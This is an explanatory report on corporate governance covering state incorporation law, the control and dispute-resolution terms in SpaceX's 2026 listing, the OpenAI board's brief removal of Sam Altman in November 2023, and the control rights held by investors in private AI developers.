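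Nevada gives directors more protection by default. Since 2001 they have generally been personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, even when accused of disloyalty. Under a 2025 amendment, a controlling shareholder's only fiduciary duty is not to use undue influence to make a director or officer breach theirs. The founder in the battery example could sell at $500 million without liability unless a shareholder proved that the founder had used undue influence to cause such a breach. Nevada also exempts most listed companies from shareholder demands to inspect their financial records, because they already publish accounts.

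### A race to the top or the bottom?

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that competition between states harms shareholders. He reasoned that managers choose where to incorporate and states want the revenue, so states offer laws that managers like. Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in companies whose legal rules protect shareholders poorly. Those companies then find it more expensive to raise money and become easier to take over. Winter concluded that managers have good reason to choose laws that investors value, and that competition improves the law.

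Winter's argument is strongest when a company first lists, because investors can then refuse to buy or demand a lower price. It is much weaker when a founder with most of the votes moves the company later, because the founder can approve the move alone and need not fear a takeover. Gregory Maffei, who controlled TripAdvisor, won a 2023 vote to move the company to Nevada although most of the other shareholders' votes were against it. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to the decision, because it found protection against unspecified future lawsuits too speculative to count as a special benefit to him.

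Cary's account doesn't easily explain why Delaware's courts ruled against controllers. The state also has reasons to keep investors' trust, since founders choose it partly because investors are comfortable with its law. But in 2025 the pressure came mainly from controllers. A controller who dislikes a ruling can reincorporate the company in another state, taking its taxes and legal business away from Delaware, while public shareholders can only sell their shares.

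Researchers have tried to measure which effect is stronger. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that from 1991 the advantage appeared only among small companies, and that it disappeared after 1996. The larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no Delaware advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002.

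The evidence on Nevada is also mixed. Michal Barzuza and David Smith reported in 2014 that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies with weak controls may have chosen Nevada, so its law may not have caused the errors. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust found that companies already in Nevada lost value after it reduced directors' liability in 2001. This is better evidence of harm because those companies had not chosen the new law. Ofer Eldar, however, found in 2018 that Nevada law did not reduce value on average and may have helped small companies, for which lawsuits are relatively expensive.

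These results do not transfer easily to Meta or Tesla, which can afford any lawsuit and whose leaders gain far more from legal protection than the owner of a small mining company does. The market's reaction to SB 21 is also hard to isolate, because investors had weeks to anticipate the law while tariff news was moving share prices. A fall in a controlled company's share price could reflect the law or the tariffs. A useful study would compare share prices over the same days at controlled Delaware companies and at similar companies without a controller.

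## SpaceX: a public listing that narrows votes, lawsuits and proposals together

In 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, took over the social network X. In February 2026 SpaceX, by then a Texas company, took over xAI. Musk controlled all three companies, so he was on both sides of each merger.

The merger made SpaceX a frontier AI developer as well as a rocket and satellite company. Including xAI, it lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for $75 billion, and trading began on 12 June. No company had raised more in an initial public offering. SpaceX later announced that the banks managing the sale had used an option to buy 83 million more shares, bringing the total to about $86 billion. SpaceX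 said it would spend the money on AI computing, rockets and satellites.

### Ten votes a share and most of the board

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before trading began, describes a charter that gives the public's Class A shares one vote each and Class B shares ten. The charter also allows for 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, though none were due to be outstanding after the listing. Musk had non-voting shares in the charter before the public bought any stock, whereas Google's founders obtained theirs only after a lawsuit and Zuckerberg dropped his first attempt days before a trial.

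Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. On a board of nine, that is five directors. All shareholders vote together on the other four, so Musk decides those seats too while he holds a majority of the votes.

The charter has no time-based sunset clause. A Class B share becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it, but keeps its ten votes if it passes to a family member or certain trusts. Musk could therefore leave control of SpaceX to his heirs. Only Musk, his family and certain related entities can receive new Class B shares.

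Reports of Musk's voting power range from 82.4% to 85.1% because SpaceX published several figures.

| Musk's voting power | Date | Includes shares he has only an option to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 85.1% | Before the listing | Yes |
| 84.4% | After the listing | Yes |
| 82.4% | After the listing | No |

The options, which cover 350 million Class B shares, explain about half of the gap between the two post-listing figures. The rest comes from using share counts taken a month apart. Several reports, including investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026), treated the earlier figure as the one Musk would keep. The final prospectus gives 82.4%, or 82.3% with the banks' extra shares, according to Orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026).

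Musk's economic stake is about half as large. Reuters, in an article carried by The Standard, put it at 42.5% in May 2026. After the listing it was about 40%, also excluding shares that he can vote but has not yet earned.

### Who could dismiss Musk?

SpaceX's charter takes away the board's usual power to dismiss the chief executive. Only holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he has more than 90% of those votes, so nobody can remove him without his consent.

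Meta's directors could at least dismiss Zuckerberg and make him use his votes to return. SpaceX's directors can refuse to approve one of Musk's plans, but he can replace most of them without a meeting or notice, because the charter lets holders with enough votes act in writing. As a controlled company, SpaceX also does not intend to have fully independent pay and nominating committees. Its directors include Antonio Gracias and Ira Ehrenpreis, who led Tesla's work on Musk's 2018 award.

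Musk told Tesla's investors in 2025 that they should be able to remove him if he went "crazy". SpaceX's investors cannot remove him, and SpaceX owns the company he founded to build advanced AI.

### Votes before the work is done

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion restricted shares. The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) explains that he earns each part of the award only if SpaceX reaches a set market value and a permanent colony on Mars has at least one million inhabitants. A second award, of about 300 million shares, replaced one he held at xAI. It depends on SpaceX's market value and on data centres in space with 100 terawatts of capacity, far more than the world's electricity supply. At the offer price the two awards would be worth about $176 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by Mint, that SpaceX called the goals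 "improbable".

Tesla asked shareholders other than Musk and his brother to approve Musk's 2018 award. SpaceX's board approved the Mars award five months before the listing, when no stock-exchange rule required independent directors to set Musk's pay. Investors in June could decide whether to buy shares, but they had no vote on the award.

Musk can already vote all 1.3 billion shares, which carry about a fifth of SpaceX's total votes. The Mars award has no deadline, so he could vote those shares for decades without anyone reaching Mars. At Tesla, he gets the votes in his 2025 award only as he earns the shares.

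The unearned shares also make Musk's control less dependent on his wealth. To choose most of the board and block his own dismissal, he needs more Class B shares than all other holders of that class combined, and they have fewer than 500 million. If he sold every share he has earned and kept only the two awards, he would still have 1.3 billion Class B shares and about 45% of all votes. He has agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the offering.

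### Suing on the company's behalf

SpaceX's bylaws set the minimum shareholding for derivative suits at 3%, the most that Texas allows. At the offer price SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion, so 3% was about $53 billion. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but a hundred pension funds would need more than $500 million of shares each.

SpaceX's filing lists the holdings of its directors, its top executives and anyone it counts as a 5% shareholder. Apart from Musk, the only holder on that list with more than 3% is a group of investment funds run by Gracias. Large index-fund managers may also pass 3% as they buy more shares, but they have little financial reason to sue.

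### Class actions and arbitration

Investors who say a company misled them can sue for their own losses, so the 3% minimum does not apply. They usually sue as a class because each loss is small. If a false statement costs an investor $20 a share on 100 shares, the $2,000 loss is less than a lawyer would charge to pursue it. Investors who together hold 100 million shares would lose $2 billion, and lawyers will take that case for a percentage of the proceeds. SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions over shareholder disputes in every court and in arbitration, where paid arbitrators hear the case in private instead of a judge.

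SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. Arbitration is a fallback, although several accounts of the listing describe it as the first step. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers most fraud in the trading of listed shares, gives federal courts exclusive authority over claims brought under it, but SpaceX argues that investors can waive this rule by buying its shares. If a court refuses in a final ruling to transfer such a claim to the Texas court, the claim goes to arbitration in Houston. If the courts will not enforce arbitration either, a federal court in Houston hears the case.

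Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the drafters expected fraud claims to end up in arbitration and chose a route there that looks like an ordinary choice of court. A shareholder cannot begin arbitration until the refusal to transfer the case can no longer be appealed, so the parties could spend years arguing over where the case belongs before anyone considers whether SpaceX told the truth.

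If shareholders bring more than three arbitration claims over the same conduct within three years, the bylaws require all but the first to wait until that one is resolved. The company and each of those shareholders then split the fees equally, and a shareholder gets their share back only by winning on every point.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened the way for these terms on 17 September 2025. A company cannot sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect, and the SEC had long refused to speed up that step for companies that required shareholders to arbitrate. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026) reports that the SEC ended this practice because it reasoned that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress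 has clearly said otherwise, and that its own job was to make companies disclose such agreements. The SEC took no position on whether any particular clause was enforceable.

Other companies may be able to follow SpaceX in requiring arbitration without moving to Texas. Delaware restricts arbitration of shareholder claims, but *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses for Federal Securities Claims* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the restriction does not cover ordinary federal securities claims.

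The timing of early investors' share sales also affects claims over the prospectus. Investors can recover losses from false statements in it without proving fraud, but only if they can show that their shares came from the offering. This becomes practically impossible once early investors' shares mix with the new ones in the market. Companies usually stop early investors from selling for 180 days. SpaceX let many of them sell up to 20% of their shares shortly after its second-quarter results, with further releases to follow. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and the board, the Council of Institutional Investors objected that this would shorten the period in which buyers had a usable claim.

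Courts have tested little of this. SpaceX's filing and Consumer Finance Monitor's analysis give the position in June 2026:

| Term | Position in the courts |
|---|---|
| 3% minimum for derivative suits | One federal district court enforced a similar rule at another Texas company |
| Limits on shareholder proposals | No court challenge yet, but SpaceX expected one eventually |
| Sending federal fraud claims to a Texas state court | Untested |
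| Arbitration of those claims | Unsettled |
| Class-action ban outside arbitration | Very little case law |

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026) were certain that someone would challenge the arrangement, which was untested when the article appeared on 22 July. They also warned that without class actions, SpaceX could face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations. The rule that makes later claims wait seems designed to prevent that.

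### Proposals that may never reach a vote

Shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta always lose when the founders oppose them, but the votes show what other shareholders think. At SpaceX, investors may not be able to bring a proposal to a vote, depending on which of two ownership requirements in its filing applies. One passage requires 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion, while another requires either $1 million of shares or 3%. At the offer price, about 7,400 shares would have met the $1 million threshold.

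Under either version, the investor must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes, which is impossible without asking Musk for his support. The rule does not apply to board nominations, but a rival candidate would lose without Musk's votes.

Bruce Herbert runs Newground Social Investment, whose proposal at Tesla won 49% of the vote in November 2025. He told Reuters that the SpaceX structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". Under SpaceX's rules, his firm might not have been able to bring the Tesla proposal to a vote.

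### Why investors bought anyway

SpaceX shares closed 19% above the offer price on their first day. By 16 June they had risen 67%, and a week later they had fallen by more than a fifth from that peak. Many buyers trusted Musk and were comfortable with his control. Joel Shulman, whose firm manages a fund that owned SpaceX shares before the listing, told Reuters, "I would rather have him making these decisions".

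Others had reason to buy even if they disliked the terms, because clients compare fund managers' returns with an index. If SpaceX makes up 3% of that index and its price rises by half, a manager who refused to buy it falls 1.5 percentage points behind and has to tell clients they missed those gains because of an objection to arbitration. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, made much the same point to Reuters before the listing. No single manager's refusal would have changed SpaceX's terms either, because other buyers would have taken the shares.

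This is investor deference in a public market. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members and associates include some of the largest investors in the world, tried to persuade SpaceX to offer better terms. Investors might have won such terms if they had refused together to buy shares, but each investor who held out alone risked losing the returns and gaining nothing in exchange.

Index funds have even less choice. A Nasdaq-100 fund, for example, must buy shares in any company that joins the index, whatever the fund's managers think of the company's charter. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, wrote that index providers had put SpaceX on a fast track into major indices held in millions of retirement accounts. The funds also cannot sell in protest while SpaceX remains in the index. Diamond (2026) called the result a "conscription" because savers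 become shareholders without deciding to.

In *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the SEC on 9 June to delay the listing, partly because retirement savers could lose money and have little recourse for misconduct. Trading began three days later. In *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance*, Chatman (2026) saw the listing as a test of investors' right to knowingly make a bad bargain. That principle fits someone who read the prospectus and bought at $135 much better than it fits a worker whose pension fund tracks an index.

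Index buying also weakens Ralph Winter's argument that investors protect themselves by paying less for shares with poor legal rights. Investors in the offering could have demanded a discount, and perhaps they got one. But they had less reason to insist on it because they knew index funds would soon have to buy at the market price.

### The case for and against the structure

Shortly before the listing, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, addressed investors who think nobody could run the company better. They first argued that a leader who creates great value may also take too much of it. SpaceX's charter lets Musk take business opportunities for himself or his other companies, unless they came to him solely in his role at SpaceX. The company is already working with Tesla on two projects whose financial terms were unsettled at the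 listing. Terms that favour Tesla would hurt SpaceX's investors, few of whom could sue.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also applied to Musk their older warnings about founders who become less able, leave control to heirs or sell most of their shares. They noted that he is free to spend his time elsewhere, as he did when he bought Twitter and when he worked for the US government. After the listing, they repeated these arguments and disclosed that Bebchuk had been an expert in the lawsuit over Musk's Tesla pay.

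Musk owns about 40% of SpaceX's equity, so he now bears about $40 of every $100 the company loses, compared with about $13.50 for Zuckerberg at Meta. This gives him a strong incentive to keep the company valuable. That incentive would weaken if he sold shares after the 366 days, and his votes would fall much more slowly than his stake.

SpaceX's defence rests mainly on Musk. In its filing, the company calls him "a driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success" and says his large stake gives him an incentive to help it succeed. It adds that the takeover defences would make a bidder negotiate with the board, and that the dispute rules would make the application of Texas law more consistent. SpaceX also warns in the filing that Musk does not work full time for the company and may sell his shares once the restriction ends.

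The takeover argument adds little, since no bidder could win control against a holder of 82% of the votes. Musk's record is a better argument, but it supports only part of the structure. Goshen and Hamdani defend founder control as a way to protect an unusual vision, but in return they want courts to police self-dealing strictly. Musk could pursue rockets, AI and Mars with secure voting control, without a $53 billion minimum for derivative suits or a ban on class actions. Those terms make it harder for investors to challenge him if he uses SpaceX to enrich himself.

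## OpenAI in November 2023: a board that removed its chief executive and lost

Under SpaceX's charter, only Musk can dismiss Musk. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had no such protection in November 2023. He owned no shares in the company, had no special votes and held one of six board seats. Four directors dismissed him at noon on Friday 17 November. By late the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and most of them had agreed to give up their own seats. Something other than voting control must explain his return.

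### A board that answered to no shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, would benefit all humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger models, and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would keep the rest. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was supposed to put the mission ahead of investors' returns, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account of the crisis in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Microsoft had invested or promised about $13 billion by November 2023 but had no seat on the board.

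Much of the sworn evidence about that board comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused Altman of abandoning the charitable mission. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after a three-week trial in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that nonprofits have no owners. OpenAI's directors therefore chose their own successors, and nobody outside the board could vote them out. They could also remove one another by majority vote, which directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do.

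Altman shared the board with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of the outsiders held equity in OpenAI, and neither their seats nor their income depended on Altman, so on paper this board was much more independent of its chief executive than Meta's or Tesla's. Dismissing him took four votes, and Sutskever joined the three outsiders to provide the fourth.

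### Why four directors wanted Altman out

Toner testified that no single incident led to the decision. She described "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had given examples in a 2024 podcast, partly transcribed in *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member*. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

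McCauley told the jury that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Outside directors see little of a company firsthand, so if they cannot rely on the chief executive's account, they cannot supervise the company, even if each omission looks minor.

Sutskever gave the outsiders their most detailed evidence, a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo only to the three outsiders, as a disappearing email. Sutskever said under oath in October 2025 that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them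 disappear".

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* also shows that some of the evidence was weak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo included a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had reportedly heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he told the directors without checking with Lightcap. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham denies that it fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between the two jobs. Sutskever also accused Altman of lying about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. In the deposition he admitted that he had not known whether the review took place or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he now thought second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

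Murati later supported much of the general picture. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported further examples in The New Yorker in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi that quotes their article at length, includes one in which Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman never mentioned this during many hours of briefing the board, and McCauley heard about it from an employee after a meeting. Farrow and Marantz also reported that Altman had privately promised Brockman and Sutskever he would resign if both asked him to. All three confirmed the promise, though Brockman called it informal and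 altruistic. It alarmed the other directors when they learned of it, because it amounted to a second board that Altman had chosen himself.

Altman disputes the conclusion more than the individual incidents. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board", blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had removed him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In 2024, OpenAI's new board defended him over ChatGPT, pointing out that the company had released it as a research project built on a model that had been available for months. That makes it easier to understand why he didn't tell the previous board about the release, though a director might still have expected to hear about it.

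Toner also had her own dispute with Altman. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. She says Altman then misled other directors to get her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever considered the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave. Altman could therefore regard her vote to remove him as self-protection, while Toner saw his campaign as more evidence that he would not accept oversight.

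### Friday: the board acts

On Thursday evening the directors told Murati she would become interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he was about to go to a Formula 1 race. Sutskever told him he was fired and an announcement would follow shortly. "How can I help?" Altman asked, according to 中国企业家杂志.

Brockman was not on that call. He said Sutskever texted him at 12:19 and told him on a second call at 12:23 that he was losing his board seat but keeping his job (O'Brien 2023). OpenAI published the news within minutes. Microsoft reportedly learned of it about a minute before that.

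In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. The directors had the advantage at that point because they had the legal authority and everyone else was surprised. Microsoft's first response even helped them, because the company said in an emailed statement that it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

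That advantage began to shrink within hours. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had given staff no detailed account. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, in Platformer, noted that more official explanations kept appearing while the actual reason remained unclear.

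### The weekend: executives and investors push back

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her position is defensible under nonprofit law, since the directors owed loyalty to the purpose, not the business. But it showed the staff that a director might sacrifice their jobs and shares. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he said this was "definitely" not one of them.

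A company lawyer also pressed Toner, warning that directors could breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. She saw this as an attempt at intimidation, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

Altman had no office to return to, so he worked from his house in San Francisco with what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Farrow and Marantz reported that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. He could have started a competing company, and many of OpenAI's best researchers would probably have joined it. Investors who stood to lose billions of dollars also wanted him back.

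The employees also had money at stake. The venture-capital firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would have let employees who had been paid partly in shares of a private company turn some of those shares into cash. The dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The directors tried to resolve the crisis without Altman. They discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the talks failed. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's account of them. By Sunday the directors were also losing the support of Murati, their interim chief executive, who was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman. That evening they used their main remaining legal power to replace her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

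### Monday and Tuesday: the staff can leave together

Shortly before midnight on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, along with colleagues, to lead a new AI research group. OpenAI's whole staff could now threaten to move to Microsoft together, instead of each having to find a job separately. Microsoft had the money and computers they needed, and a contractual licence to use OpenAI's existing technology.

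By Monday morning, employees were circulating a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. The first published version had about 500 signatures, and later reports put the total above 700, out of about 770 employees. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

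The outsiders kept legal control after Sutskever's reversal because they were three of the four directors who remained after the removal of Altman and Brockman. They could have kept Shear and refused to resign indefinitely, but they could not make anyone work for them.

Shear did not give the board much support either. He threatened to resign unless it showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Without seeing that evidence, he could not defend the dismissal to 700 angry employees.

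Altman could not return without the outsiders' votes, because only they could legally appoint a new board. They used this power to obtain concessions. OpenAI announced the agreement at about 10 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined the board as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman also accepted an independent review.

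Nadella helped bring about this outcome, although Microsoft had no vote. A comment that ABC7 News carried after his 2026 testimony called him "instrumental" in the reinstatement and in choosing the new directors. Fortune (2023) reported that by 29 November Altman's return was official and Sutskever had left the board.

### What the review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately in its announcement and had acted within its "broad discretion". But it also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

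The review also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether the directors were right to remove him, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it has no duty to dismiss, for example if it expects someone else to do better. The new board made its own judgement on that question, expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

According to WilmerHale, the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Some readers concluded that safety played no part. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called the contrast between safety and trust a red herring, because Toner had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Both accounts can be true, since directors may have no complaint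 about any particular product and still conclude that they would not hear about a dangerous one.

OpenAI never published the full findings of the review that cleared Altman, the best-resourced inquiry into his dismissal. It released only a few paragraphs, which it wrote itself. The Decoder reported Toner and McCauley's complaint that nobody had explained how the review reached its conclusion. Farrow and Marantz later reported that there was no written report, only oral briefings. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his return had received a briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called this claim "an absolute, outright lie".

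### Why did the board lose?

One explanation is that the directors were unprepared. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". On this view, the board would have won if it had investigated carefully, explained its decision publicly and chosen a successor committed to the job. A prepared board would surely have handled Murati better. She had supplied much of the evidence and accepted the interim post, yet within two days she was working to bring Altman back.

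But to prepare, the directors would have had to tell more executives, lawyers or investors, any of whom might have warned Altman in time for him to rally his supporters before the vote. Publishing the memo might not have helped either, because its second-hand claims were easy to attack. Much of the directors' case has since become public, some of it in sworn testimony, and Altman has kept his job. That is only weak evidence that an explanation would have failed in 2023, because by the time those details came out he had a friendlier board and the immediate crisis was over.

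OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft is a second possible explanation for the board's defeat. OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centres to run ChatGPT and had yet to receive much of the promised investment. If this dependence decided the outcome, even a well-prepared board would lose whenever its company's main supplier preferred the chief executive, and would be safer with several suppliers. But Microsoft's statement on Friday showed that it was willing to work with Murati at first, which is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. Microsoft offered Altman a job only after key staff had begun to leave and talks on his return had failed. It contributed to the board's defeat mainly by giving OpenAI's staff another place to work.

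The employees' financial interest explains why so many might want to sign. Suppose an employee expects her shares to be worth $2 million if Altman returns and $500,000 if he does not. If her signature raises the chance of his return by one percentage point, it is worth $15,000 to her, and it does not bind her to resign. But her shares would lose much of their value if the staff really left, so she would do best if the threat worked without anyone resigning. A prepared board could have weakened the threat by getting Thrive to promise that the share sale would go ahead without Altman, though Thrive might not have agreed.

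Employees had reasons to sign besides money and trust in Altman, so the number of signatures does not show how many trusted him. Sutskever said that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed and was not worried about his equity. Toner has suggested that employees who feared OpenAI would fall apart could hardly refuse to sign, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on her 2024 interview. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that Altman, asked in November 2026 about the 700 employees who had threatened to quit, instead credited a team that shared the same mission. He also said that holding no shares in OpenAI had been a mistake, because it had confused people about his motives.

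The broadest explanation is that any board is powerless without outside support. A board can appoint whomever it likes, but it cannot make engineers stay or suppliers keep supplying. Directors of an ordinary company can appeal to shareholders. OpenAI's directors were acting for humanity, which could not support them with votes, signatures or computing power. If this explanation is right, preparation helps only to the extent that it wins allies, and a board that cannot win them will lose even with good evidence and good lawyers.

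Uber's experience fits this last account. In 2017 several of its largest investors demanded that Travis Kalanick, its co-founder, resign as chief executive, and he did, even though he and his allies held a large share of the votes. He had lost the support of the people funding the company, which Altman kept despite having no votes. The cases differ in many other ways. For example, months of public scandals had given Uber's investors a reason to act.

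The order of events at OpenAI suggests that the staff and Microsoft together mattered most. The directors held out through Brockman's resignation and the investors' complaints, and on Sunday night they still rejected Altman and hired Shear. They gave way after Microsoft had offered the staff jobs and nearly all of them had threatened to leave. Better preparation, such as securing Murati's support and Microsoft's neutrality before the announcement, might have kept the staff and Microsoft from combining against the board, but it would have done little once they had.

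Toner stands by the decision. When the host of the podcast Decoder asked her in November 2026 whether she would vote to fire Altman again, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She said her position on whether Altman can be trusted was clear, but that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people with more points of view. In 2023 a board already had the formal power to replace Altman, but the four directors who used it had almost no support.

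## Investors in privately held AI developers: what their money buys

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor when the directors dismissed Altman, but it had no vote on the decision. Investors in a private company usually insist on more control, because they cannot easily sell their shares if they dislike its leadership. They negotiate control rights before they pay, while the founder still needs the money.

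### What the usual rights can stop

Venture-capital funds normally buy preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders do if the company sells itself or closes. The rights that come with them vary, but most deals use some of these:

| Right | What the investor gets | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on budgets, funding and the chief executive | Only what most other directors also oppose |
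| Observer seat | Attendance at board meetings without a vote | Nothing directly |
| Protective provisions | A veto over listed decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead | Those decisions |
| Information rights | Accounts, budgets and forecasts | Nothing directly |
| Conversion terms | A swap of preferred shares, or a loan, into ordinary shares | Nothing directly, though the terms can penalise a company that misses a condition |
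| Redemption right | Repayment on demand after a set date | Further spending, if the company still has the cash |

A veto usually belongs to the preferred shareholders as a group, so a fund with a tenth of the preferred shares cannot use it alone. Vetoes also seldom cover products, so investors can often stop a founder from selling the company at a low price but usually cannot stop the release of a model that its safety staff consider dangerous.

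Investors decide whether to convert preferred shares into ordinary shares mostly by which would pay them more. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up. If the company later sells for $400 million, the fund takes its $100 million back, because 10% of the price would be only $40 million. It converts if the price is above $1 billion. When a company lists, preferred shares normally convert automatically and early investors lose the vetoes attached to them, while a founder whose shares carry ten votes each can keep control.

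### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's early agreements entitled it to a share of OpenAI's profits. Fortune reported in January 2023 that Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment and 49% after that, up to a limit. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) puts the reported limit at $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft had invested.

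Microsoft's formal say was much smaller. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, examined both companies' contracts and internal documents. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never appointed one, and the 2023 agreements removed the right. After Altman returned, Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer, which it gave up in July 2024. It kept the kind of vetoes financial investors normally have.

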